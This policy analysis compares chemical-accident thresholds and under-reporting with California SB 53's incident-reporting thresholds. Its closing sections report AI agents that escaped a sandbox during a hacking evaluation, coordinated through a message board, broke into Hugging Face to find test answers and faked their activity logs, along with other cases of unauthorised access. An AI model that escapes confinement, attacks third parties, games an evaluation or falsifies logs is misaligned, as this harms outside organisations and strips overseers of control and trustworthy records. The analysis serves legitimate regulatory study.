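American law divides chemical safety regulation between two agencies. Both wrote their rules after a series of disasters in the 1980s, the worst of which was at Bhopal, India, in December 1984. About 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped there and killed an estimated 2,000 people within a short period, according to *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate plants. The amount that escaped at Bhopal was more than 250 times the quantity that would now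 put a European site in the upper tier.

OSHA issued its process safety management standard in 1992 to protect workers. It applies to any process that involves one of 131 listed chemicals above a set quantity, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable liquid or gas in one place. The employer must run a 14-part safety programme, which includes analysing what could go wrong in each process.

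The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with its risk management programme, which protects the public and the environment outside the plant. Companies must file a plan with the agency if they exceed the threshold for any chemical on the EPA's own list of toxic and flammable substances. The EPA sorts processes into three levels. The lightest duties apply if a worst-case release would not significantly affect the public and the process has had no accident with specified off-site consequences in the past five years. The EPA uses the quantity of a chemical to decide which companies are covered, and predicted harm to help decide how much they must do. Neither American rule has a general requirement like the EU's to add together the quantities of different toxic chemicals.

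The CSB's 2020 reporting rule is based on consequences instead of tonnage. A company must report an accidental release within eight hours if it causes a death, an injury that requires a hospital stay, or at least $1 million in property damage. That damage threshold is a thousandth of SB 53's because the CSB needs to learn of accidents quickly to decide which to investigate.

### What the lists missed

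In its 2002 study, the CSB examined accidents caused by uncontrolled chemical reactions. It searched more than 40 sources and found 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Of these, 48 were fatal and killed 108 people in total. The CSB then checked whether the chemicals involved came under the two rules:

| | Covered | Not covered | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
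| OSHA rule | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| EPA rule | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Many of these incidents happened before the rules existed, so the percentages measure how well the lists match the danger, not whether the rules prevented accidents. The CSB also warned that its data were only a sample and too incomplete to show trends. Still, a list that misses at least half of the known cases has a serious gap.

The gap came from the way the agencies chose the chemicals. OSHA took its reactive chemicals from a 1975 publication by the National Fire Protection Association, which rated 325 substances from 0 to 4 for instability. OSHA listed only the 38 rated 3 or 4. But the association had designed the ratings to help firefighters in an emergency. They describe how unstable a substance is by itself and, except for reactions with water, don't account for what happens when it comes into contact with another chemical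 or gets too hot. The EPA could not find a sound technical test for reactivity, so it listed no chemicals for being reactive.

In April 1995, workers at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, were blending aluminium powder, rated 1, with sodium hydrosulfite, rated 2. Water got into the blender, probably because of a mechanical failure, and the mixture began to heat up. It exploded as employees tried to empty the blender, killing five of them. Neither ingredient was on OSHA's list, although a safety data sheet from Napp's customer rated the finished mixture 3.

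Six labour unions asked OSHA to add the chemicals rated 1 and 2. The CSB calculated that even this longer list would include less than half of the chemicals in its 167 incidents. Two industry associations opposed any change, arguing that it would be very costly, especially for small businesses, and bring little benefit. The CSB concluded that regulators should look at combinations of chemicals and the conditions inside each process instead of using a list. Coverage would be harder to determine this way than by looking up a name and a weight, but it would still be possible, because publicly available literature had already described the hazards involved in more than 90% of the incidents.

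The EU's categories cover more substances than the American lists because they include any substance that reacts violently with water. However, the duties start only at 100 tonnes, far more than a blender holds.

### West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at a fertiliser distributor in the small city of West, Texas. About 20 minutes after firefighters began to respond, about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate detonated. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and injured more than 260 people. According to CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the company had 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate in a wooden building, another 100 tons in a railcar, and 17 tons of anhydrous ammonia in tanks.

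The EPA's rule covered the ammonia, whose tanks survived the blast, but not the ammonium nitrate that exploded. The company therefore had no duty under that rule to review the ammonium nitrate. Its 2011 plan for the ammonia named toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards, and did not mention fire or explosion.

OSHA's list did not include ammonium nitrate either. Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures including by regulators led to explosion that claimed 15 lives* reports that the CSB found OSHA had left it out by mistake, even though its reactivity should have put it on the list. CSB's *West Preliminary Findings* says OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s and shelved the idea in 2001.

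Seveso III would probably not have covered the site either. All the ammonium nitrate at West, including the railcar, came to at most 160 US tons (about 145 tonnes), or 12% of the EU's lower-tier quantity for fertiliser-grade material. The ammonia was at about 31% of its own limit, so the two add up to about 43%, well below the 100% at which the directive applies. The directive has a much lower limit of 10 tonnes for certain rejected or returned ammonium nitrate that no longer meets safety specifications, but the stock at West was ordinary fertiliser until the fire heated it and contaminated it with soot and molten building materials.

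A qualifying quantity does not depend on a site's location, but location made this explosion worse. A school stood about 550 feet from the centre of the blast and a nursing home about 630 feet away. The school was empty when the explosion happened, shortly before 8 p.m. The CSB found 19 other sites in Texas that stored more than 10,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home.

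The CSB recommended in 2016 that the EPA add ammonium nitrate to its list. The EPA left it out of its January 2017 amendments and planned no immediate action, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*. Six years later, the EPA told the CSB that it intended to evaluate the idea in a future action, according to a later *Status Change Summary* (2023). A trade association for fertiliser dealers objected to a different proposal, to apply OSHA's rule to their shops. The association put the cost at more than $100 million and pointed out that the ammonia tanks had withstood the blast, according to Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion*. That is a reasonable argument against stricter rules for ammonia, but not against regulating ammonium nitrate.

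The same kind of gap appeared in a later explosion at a company called Optima. Primatech, a consultancy, reports that neither agency's rule covered the process and that the CSB again blamed reliance on fixed lists.

### The Seveso accident under SB 53's numbers

The EU directive is named after an accident that a casualty threshold could easily have missed. On 10 July 1976 a reactor overheated at a chemical plant near Seveso, north of Milan, and released a cloud containing dioxin. The dioxin was a by-product of making trichlorophenol, an ingredient of disinfectants and weedkillers. Nobody died at the time. In the following months doctors diagnosed about 200 cases of chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease, mostly in children. More than 700 people had to leave their homes, and the authorities slaughtered tens of thousands of animals to keep dioxin out of the food supply.

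If a developer foresaw an accident with exactly these effects, SB 53's casualty test would depend on the number of serious injuries, since there were no deaths. The Act, whose other conditions are left aside here, does not define "serious injury". If chloracne counts, about 200 cases are four times the threshold. If an injury has to threaten life or require a long hospital stay, the accident probably falls far short.

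Long-term illnesses would be difficult to include in a count of casualties. Researchers who followed the exposed population for decades found somewhat more cases of certain cancers than expected, particularly cancers of the blood and lymphatic system. Such studies can show that a group had more cancers than normal, but usually cannot show which patients would have stayed healthy without the dioxin.

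The accident would probably fall short of the damage threshold. By a common estimate, the plant's owners paid roughly 300 million Swiss francs for clean-up and compensation, some of it for injuries rather than property damage. The total was less than $200 million at the exchange rates of the time, and is probably still below $1 billion after adjusting for inflation.

The case is much clearer under Annex VI. Estimates of the dioxin released range from a few hundred grams to tens of kilograms, all above the 50-gram threshold (5% of the upper-tier quantity). The evacuation also qualifies, since keeping 700 people away from home for one day amounts to 16,800 person-hours, more than 30 times the minimum. A government would know it had to notify the Commission without deciding whether chloracne is serious or waiting decades for cancer statistics.

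This comparison is a little unfair to SB 53, because reporting an accident is a much lighter duty than assessing a risk in advance. But Seveso III would also require advance planning for such an accident, since a cloud of dioxin over a town is a serious danger however many people it injures.

### Tonnage and computing power

Qualifying quantities resemble the computing-power thresholds in SB 53 (10^26 operations) and the EU's AI Act (10^25). A company can tell whether it has reached either kind of threshold without predicting how many people might die.

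The National Fire Protection Association's rating of 1 for aluminium powder took little account of what a plant might mix it with. A computing total similarly leaves out what a model is connected to, even though the same model is more dangerous if it can run code, spend money or control laboratory equipment than if it can only answer questions.

The analogy also fails because ten tonnes of chlorine are as poisonous today as they were in 2012, when the EU adopted the directive, whereas better training methods allow developers to achieve more with the same 10^26 computing operations. A threshold that covers the most capable models when a legislature passes it may therefore not cover equally capable ones a few years later, even if nobody tries to avoid it.

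Annex I also sets a separate figure for each type of danger, based on toxicology and experience of past accidents. Its upper-tier quantity for fuel is 25 million times that for dioxin. SB 53, by contrast, uses one figure for every kind of frontier model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological data at a thousandth of the general figure. But regulators have few AI accidents on which to base such figures.

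Adding fractions of a threshold also makes less sense for AI models. It is reasonable for chlorine and ammonia because one fire can release both onto the same neighbours. But two models each trained with 60% of the threshold amount of computing power are not necessarily as dangerous together as one model trained with 120%.

A chemical company can make its site safer by shipping some of its chlorine away, and an inspector can confirm that the tank is empty. An AI developer, however, cannot reduce the computing power it has already used to train a model. Deleting the model does not help if someone else has a copy, because each copy can do as much as the original. The computing total also stays the same however many copies exist.

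## How do firms respond when a safety law sets a cutoff?

The chemical plant in the earlier example could leave the EU regime by cutting its chlorine from 5 tonnes to 3.5, which would make the site slightly safer. But a firm can also get under a cutoff without becoming safer, by not reporting an accident, counting its victims late, treating one event as two, or lying about the numbers. Official statistics can look much the same in all of these cases, so it is hard to judge how well a cutoff works.

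Reporting rules provide some of the clearest evidence, because American regulators have moved several reporting cutoffs in recent years.

### From three hospitalised workers to one

In January 2015 OSHA lowered its reporting cutoff from three hospitalised workers to one, and added amputations and the loss of an eye. Employers reported 10,388 severe injuries in the first year, including 7,636 hospitalisations and 2,644 amputations (Michaels, 2016, *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program*). Michaels ran OSHA at the time and had an interest in showing that the change had worked.

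OSHA does not seem to have published a count of three-worker accidents from before the change, so a clean before-and-after comparison is impossible. OSHA's *Occupational Injury and Illness Recording and Reporting Requirements* (2014) predicted that the agency would hear about roughly 30 times as many serious events.

OSHA forecast 117,000 reports a year nationwide if every employer complied. Federal OSHA is responsible for only about half of American workers, but employers reported less than a fifth of even half that number. The forecast was probably too high, though. OSHA had used the top of its range of estimates, which came from 2001 data, and suspected it was an overestimate.

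A second calculation came much closer. Six states already required employers to report single hospitalisations, and received about 4,200 reports a year between 2002 and 2010. Scaled up by employment, that gives 25,000 a year for the whole country, about half of which (12,500) would go to federal OSHA. These estimates are a little low because Kentucky's rule began only in 2006 and Washington's in 2009. OSHA suspected that employers in these states were failing to report many cases, and thought the figure might be a realistic guide to how many reports it would receive. Business Insurance's *OSHA says injury report tally falls short in first year* mentions an agency projection of 12,000 reports. OSHA therefore seems to have expected a lot of non-compliance before the rule began.

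Michaels estimated that employers failed to report "perhaps 50% or more" of severe injuries, based partly on state records of workers' compensation claims. The best check on this estimate comes from Massachusetts, where the health department used compensation records to identify 120 of the most serious amputations. Employers had reported only 38 (32%) to OSHA, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2018). The sample is small and covers one type of injury in one state, but amputations are hard to overlook, and the reporting rate for less obvious injuries could well be lower.

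Large employers filed most of the first year's reports, and Michaels thought that many smaller ones did not report because they did not know about the rule. Others decided that not reporting would cost them little, and they had some reason to think so. Between January 2015 and April 2017, OSHA issued 1,865 citations for late reporting, with initial penalties that averaged about $2,800. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General examined 21 late reports and concluded that OSHA should have imposed a penalty in 17 of them. A few employers went further. One manufacturer parked forklifts in front of the doors to an entire production line, turned off the lights and told the workers to be quiet while inspectors were in the building.

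The lower cutoff did reveal hazards that the old one had hidden. OSHA's office in Atlanta noticed a run of reports about deli and restaurant workers who had lost fingertips in food slicers, and it sent safety advice to more than 3,000 locations. An accident of this kind would not have met the old cutoff of three people in hospital.

It is less clear whether the change prevented injuries. Employers reported 6.7 severe injuries per 100,000 full-time workers in 2024, down from an average of 7.8 over the previous nine years, according to OSHA's *2024 Annual Report of work-related severe injuries and illnesses*. Workplaces may have become safer, or employers may have reported a smaller share of injuries. OSHA lists under-reporting among the limits of the data. During the 2014 rulemaking, a roofing trade association asked how the earlier cut in the threshold, from five workers to three, had affected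 safety. OSHA replied that it had lacked the means to measure this.

A low cutoff also achieves little if firms ignore the duty to report. Many American employers must send OSHA a yearly summary of injuries, even if that year's accidents were minor. Congress's audit office, GAO, estimated that 451,000 workplaces were required to have summaries filed for 2016 and that employers filed them for only 159,000.

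### How inflation lowered the pipeline threshold

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates American pipelines, defines a gas leak as a reportable incident if it kills someone, puts someone in hospital or causes enough property damage, according to a history of its reporting criteria (PHMSA, 2025). The damage threshold was $50,000 for decades, a figure that dates from the 1980s according to the legal site LexBlog. In 2021 the agency raised it to $122,000 and began adjusting it for inflation every year. The threshold reached $149,700 in July 2025, according to PHMSA's *2025 Gas Property Damage Reporting Threshold Inflation Adjustment* (2025).

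If $122,000 in 2021 was worth about as much as $50,000 when the rule began, the old threshold had lost almost 60% of its real value. Operators had to report smaller and smaller leaks, although nobody had decided that they should. Even if the pipes stayed equally safe, the number of reported incidents would therefore tend to rise gradually and then fall in 2021.

The $1 billion damage threshold in SB 53 has the same weakness, because the Act does not adjust it for inflation. At 3% inflation, it would lose half its value in about 24 years. The 50-person threshold would not change, so the amount of damage implicitly treated as equivalent to one casualty would fall from $20 million to about $10 million in today's money.

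Regulators can also change which incidents meet a threshold without changing the number. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2025) describes a rule the agency issued in July 2025 that excluded certain indirect costs of investigating and repairing a leak from the damage total. The agency later withdrew the rule and proposed a new version in April 2026 (PHMSA, 2026). Suppose a leak does $120,000 of direct damage and the operator spends another $40,000 on these indirect costs. The total is above the $149,700 threshold if those costs count and below it if they don't. Anyone who compares accident numbers across such a change needs to know which costs counted as well as what the threshold was.

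### Automated vehicles

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or the driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise. It relaxed the order in 2025. Among other changes, companies now have five days instead of one to report a fatal crash, and some minor crashes have a $1,000 property damage threshold for reporting, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

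Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes a rule change that frees companies from reporting a crash if another vehicle bumps into an automated one, the damage is less than $1,000, and nobody needs a hospital or a tow truck. A minor crash must still be reported if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck something itself. This threshold is fairly sensible, since it removes the small crashes that are least likely to reveal a software fault. The cutoff moved further for driver assistance. According to NHTSA, a tow-away alone now triggers a report only if the vehicle has an automated driving system.

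NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash and ended monthly reports from companies with no crashes to declare, according to its 2026 notice. The first change removes duplicate reports, but the second removes a statement that a regulator could later prove false. A company that files nothing may now have had no crashes or may have failed to report them.

This makes the figures from before and after June 2025 hard to compare, and NHTSA archives the older data files separately. A fall in reported crashes after that date would be poor evidence that the vehicles had improved.

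### Staying below a chemical limit

When many firms respond to a cutoff in the same way, researchers can sometimes see bunching in the data, meaning an unusual number of firms or reported figures just below the line. Economists have found bunching around tax brackets and rules based on staff numbers. There seems to be no comparable published study of how much chemical companies store around the limits in American law or Seveso III, even though these rules are old.

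Such a study would have to account for the standard sizes of chemical containers. The EPA's threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds, and a common type of cylinder holds 2,000, so a water utility exceeds the threshold only when it has a second cylinder. Many utilities would therefore hold exactly 2,000 pounds even if none had ever thought about the rule.

Firms sometimes leave the regime by removing the hazard. In 2006 the Center for American Progress, a think tank, surveyed American facilities that had dropped out of the EPA's programme. It identified 284, in 47 states, that had greatly reduced the danger to their neighbours, mostly by switching to safer chemicals or processes. Some water utilities, for instance, replaced chlorine gas with liquid bleach or ultraviolet light. The survey could not show how typical these cases were, because facilities chose whether to answer. Some also had reasons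 other than the law to switch, such as fear of terrorism after 2001.

Part of the hazard may also have moved. Manufacturers make bleach from chlorine, so some of the gas that water utilities used to store now goes by rail to bleach factories. Towns near the utilities are safer, but people near the factories and railway lines may not be.

Keeping smaller stocks to stay under a cutoff can also add risk elsewhere. Suppose a plant uses 400 tonnes of chlorine a year and receives it in 20 deliveries of 20 tonnes. To stay under Seveso III's lower-tier limit of 10 tonnes, it could switch to 50 deliveries of 8 tonnes. The worst possible leak from its tank would be smaller, but there would be 30 more journeys a year, and workers would have to connect and disconnect a hose 30 more times. The total risk could rise or fall, and the extra risk on the road would fall outside the directive.

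French employment law is a better-studied case. For years, a firm that reached 50 employees had to take on several duties, such as setting up a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found a sharp drop in the number of firms at that point, with more than twice as many reporting 49 employees as 50. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later compared the figures with payroll records and found that much of the drop came from firms under-reporting their staff, though it had first looked like evidence that firms were refusing to grow.

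### China's accident grades

China's central government, the State Council, issued regulations in 2007 that sort workplace accidents into four grades. An accident belongs to the highest grade for which it meets any one of three tests.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss (yuan) | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million | County government |
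| Relatively large | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10 million to under 50 million | City government |
| Major | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50 million to under 100 million | Provincial government |
| Especially serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | State Council |

The top grade starts at about $14 million in losses, far below SB 53's $1 billion.

Having several grades makes each jump in consequences smaller, but each step still gives someone a reason to want a lower death toll, and the people who first report the toll often have the most to lose from a high one. The province investigates an accident with 29 deaths, which its own officials may have failed to prevent, while the central government investigates one with 30. In the original regulations, fines also rose from 500,000 to 2 million yuan for a major accident to 2 million to 5 million yuan for an especially serious one.

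### The death ceilings

From 2004 the central government also gave each province a yearly "death ceiling" for several categories of accident. Officials who exceeded a ceiling damaged their chances of promotion. The ceiling was an aggregate criterion, since it applied to the total deaths from separate accidents.

Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, divided the number of deaths each province reported by its ceiling, so a ratio of 1 means the province exactly met its ceiling. They found many ratios at 1 or slightly below, and far fewer just above it. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman gave the example of provincial leaders who made sure to report 1,300 deaths "but not 1,301".

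This looks suspicious because accidents are partly random. Suppose a province controls its risks so well that it can expect exactly 1,300 deaths a year. If the deaths are independent, the actual number will still typically vary by about 36 in either direction (the square root of 1,300). It has about an 11% chance of falling between 1,291 and 1,300, and about the same chance of falling between 1,301 and 1,310. Better safety would lower the expected number, but it would not produce many provinces just under the cutoff and hardly any just over it.

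Fisman said the data showed no such break as late as the third quarter, so the adjustment came at the end of the year, when officials knew how close they were to the limit on deaths.

Some of the missing deaths may have been prevented rather than hidden. A province with 1,290 deaths in early December could close its most dangerous mines until January, which would produce some bunching and save lives, at least for a month. It's harder to see how officials could control road deaths so precisely. Fisman and Wang describe the gap as suggestive of manipulation, which seems right, but their method can't show how many deaths officials concealed.

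Some evidence suggests the programme also encouraged real effort. Provinces that tied city officials' promotions to safety reported larger falls in deaths. But these are reported deaths, so officials under more pressure may have become better at preventing accidents, better at hiding them, or both. The researchers found no sign that provinces overreported deaths to get a higher ceiling the next year.

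Independent measurements can help show whether reported figures near a cutoff are accurate. Chinese cities had a target for the number of "blue sky" days, on which an official pollution index was no higher than 100. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* examined 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009 and found a break in the reported figures at 100. Cities competing for an environmental award were less likely to report a figure just above 100 when they were close to their target in the last quarter. Yet the index still tracked visibility and satellite measurements of the air, which suggests that officials altered figures near the cutoff but did not invent the whole series. Satellites can't provide a similar check on counts of accident victims.

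### How deaths and injuries drop out of the count

Many injuries are missing from official records because employers are not legally required to report them. In 2014, for example, an employer with two workers in hospital could legally decide not to call OSHA. Lowering the cutoff, rather than punishing firms, would fill this gap.

Delay can keep deaths out of an official toll even when nobody is dishonest. The Chinese regulations require companies to update the toll of an ordinary workplace accident for 30 days, but only for seven days after a road accident or fire. A driver who dies on the eighth day can be left out, and so could one whose death is recorded late. Such delays probably account for only a small part of the undercount on China's roads, since most people who die of crash injuries do so within a week. Police figures showed about 58,000 road deaths in 2016, while the World Health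 Organization estimated about 256,000.

Whether a firm can split one incident into several smaller ones that fall below the cutoff depends on how the law defines an event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that two aircraft meant two insured events, which would have doubled a policy limit of about $3.5 billion. The insurers argued that there had been one event. Juries found one event for some insurers and two for others, because the policies used different wording. Under SB 53, the developer would be the one with a reason to split. If a model attacked three hospitals over a weekend and left 20 casualties at each, its developer could argue that these were three incidents, none of which reached the threshold.

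Falsification is different because the person reporting knows the number is wrong. In March 2013 a gas explosion killed 36 people at the Babao coal mine in Jilin province. After tip-offs from the public, investigators found that the company had hidden seven of the deaths. Without those seven, the toll would have been 29, one short of the top grade. OSHA found a smaller example after a temporary worker fell through a roof. According to Michaels, the employer waited three days to report the accident, bought the missing safety equipment and coached other workers to say they had always had it.

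### A handful of AI developers

Statistical tests for bunching need more data than the AI industry will produce. If nobody manipulates the figures, an incident close to a threshold is about as likely to land just above it as just below. Four reports in a row would fall just below it by chance one time in 16, and five in a row one time in 32. A regulator would therefore need at least five incidents with close to 50 casualties before it had even modest grounds for suspicion, and that many incidents would be a much more serious problem than misreporting.

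OSHA's 50% estimate of under-reporting is not a good guide to AI either. Much of the under-reporting seems to have come from small employers who had never heard of the rule, whereas frontier developers have lawyers who followed these bills through the legislature. Regulators also have far fewer AI developers to watch. In 2010, OSHA and its state partners inspected about 1% of the 7.5 million workplaces under their authority. A state with a dozen large developers could examine them all every year if it had the legal power and enough technical staff.

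The incentives are more likely to carry over to AI companies. Some employers did not report incidents because the penalty was small, and New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company above the $500 million cutoff. The problems caused by inflation and changing definitions do not depend on the number of firms.

Massachusetts could check employers' reports against compensation claims, which separately recorded the same injuries. AI incidents have no comparable second record. A hospital may know that a patient was poisoned but not that a model helped the poisoner, while the developer may have the conversation but never learn what happened next. Regulators would have to connect the injury to the conversation, perhaps by requiring developers to keep logs and allowing investigators to request them after a serious event.

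SB 53 mostly applies its 50-casualty figure to forecasts rather than to harm that has occurred. A developer whose first estimate is 55 casualties could reach 45 by assuming a slightly faster emergency response. It would not have to hide a death or falsify a record, and the assumption might even be reasonable. To challenge the assumption, an inspector would have to see the calculation and know enough to redo it.

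## What have AI developers assessed and reported under these definitions?

SB 53's definitions have applied only since 1 January 2026. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked another company, and California officials concluded that the law did not require a report. The 50-casualty threshold had very little to do with that conclusion, and it also seems to have had little influence on which risks developers choose to study.

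### Four kinds of reportable incident

A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four kinds:

| Incident | Must harm have occurred? | Do the 50-person and $1 billion figures matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Yes, a death or bodily injury | No |
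| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, a death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No | Yes, because the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

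The 24-hour duty is weaker than it looks because it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. For example, if a developer loses control of a model that is about to shut down a hospital's equipment, the loss-of-control category does not apply until somebody is hurt, so it does not require the developer to warn anyone beforehand.

According to Counsel Stack, the state's incident reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports.

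*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the think tank LawAI (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), reports that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but a shorter deadline does not extend the reporting requirement to events outside the definition.

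In AGORA's text of the bill, California's legislators call timely incident reports essential for monitoring and responding to dangerous new capabilities. Yet three of the four incident categories apply only after harm has occurred. OSHA also waits for an injury, but it hears about thousands a year and can look for patterns. Nobody would want to wait for that many harmful AI incidents in order to learn from them.

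### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a model more capable than any OpenAI had released. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access.

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, dates the escape to around 9 July. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

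Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, and on 21 July it disclosed that its own models were responsible. It also told a reporter that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could leave one another messages, and about 700 had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigators to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

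If the breach had been reportable, OpenAI's 15 days to report it would have run out on 2 or 3 August. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency services office, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

### Which condition excluded it?

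Neither statement identifies the condition that the breach failed to meet, so the explanation has to come from the statute.

The incident is most naturally described as a loss of control. The Act does not define the phrase, but it would seem to cover agents that leave a sandbox and attack another company for three days without their developer's knowledge. The incident did not meet this category's requirements because the attack caused no known death or bodily injury. A single injury would have been enough, since the 50-person threshold does not apply to this category.

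The category for model weights has the same injury requirement. Public accounts also do not suggest that anyone stole or altered the weights of OpenAI's models.

The statutory thresholds did matter for the second category, harm from a catastrophic risk. The breach arguably met the definition's other conditions. It was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, the models had evaded their developer's control, and the episode could count as a single incident. But the known financial harm was far below $1 billion. A lower damage threshold might have covered the breach, though it is hard to say how low, because neither company seems to have published a cost estimate. Lowering the casualty threshold from 50 people to one would not have changed the result.

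The answer is much less clear for the last category, deception, which is the only one that does not require harm. Arnold and Llerena break deception into elements and find each one uncertain.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena noted in July that public reports did not indicate whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs, which emerged later, make this requirement considerably easier to meet. Snow's statement to the hearing also came before the investigators published their findings.

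The deception must also have occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion appears only in the deception category and removes only behaviour that the test was meant to produce. Press accounts described it more broadly. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI had designed a test of hacking ability, and nothing suggests it wanted the agents to deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met, and that seems the better reading, although a lawyer could reply that a test which rewards breaking through security controls invites this sort of behaviour.

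Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element, because a breach with little financial harm and no injuries is far less severe than an event that kills dozens of people or destroys $1 billion of property. But the incident showed that models could escape confinement and attack a third party without help, which probably should have raised estimates of the chance of a very costly autonomous cyberattack. The Act sets neither a baseline for measuring an increase in risk nor a threshold for a "material" one.

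The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the statute did not compel it. The injury requirement clearly kept the breach out of the loss-of-control category. The statutory figures kept it out of the second category and may have kept it out of the deception category. The exclusion for evaluations probably did not matter. Without the words "causing death or bodily injury" in the loss-of-control category, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the breach, even with both figures unchanged.

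### The response

Arnold and Llerena argue that the deception category reverses the order of reporting and investigation. A developer often cannot tell whether an incident shows deception or increased risk until someone investigates it, and reports are meant to start that investigation. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and would add unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or failed safeguards. They would keep narrow definitions for more burdensome duties. They also want to give an agency the power to revise the categories, since events that are surprising now may become routine.

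GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, similarly recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach. But the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another.

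Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach. He is probably right. The final version of SB 1047 required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested. That test required neither an injury nor deception. However, OpenAI could still have argued that the breach did not increase the risk of a harm as large as the bill's $500 million threshold.

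OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition has no casualty or damage threshold. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not escapes that don't put a third party's confidential information at risk. The day before it admitted to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. That escape might well fall outside the proposed definition.

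The request may also serve OpenAI's commercial interests. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says monitoring costs could become a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he adds that the protections might be necessary anyway. His objection applies more to continuous monitoring, which takes staff and computing power, than to a duty to send the state a short report.

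OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach though no law required it to, and its public account contained more than the state's form would have required. A wider reporting duty would matter more for incidents that companies do not disclose voluntarily. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents took over a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed it, and according to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover it either. The law also did not cover incidents at Anthropic and Meta in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

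On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to consider expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones. The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting, state safety standards and mandatory independent testing. None of the headline proposals mentions the 50-person or $1 billion figures.

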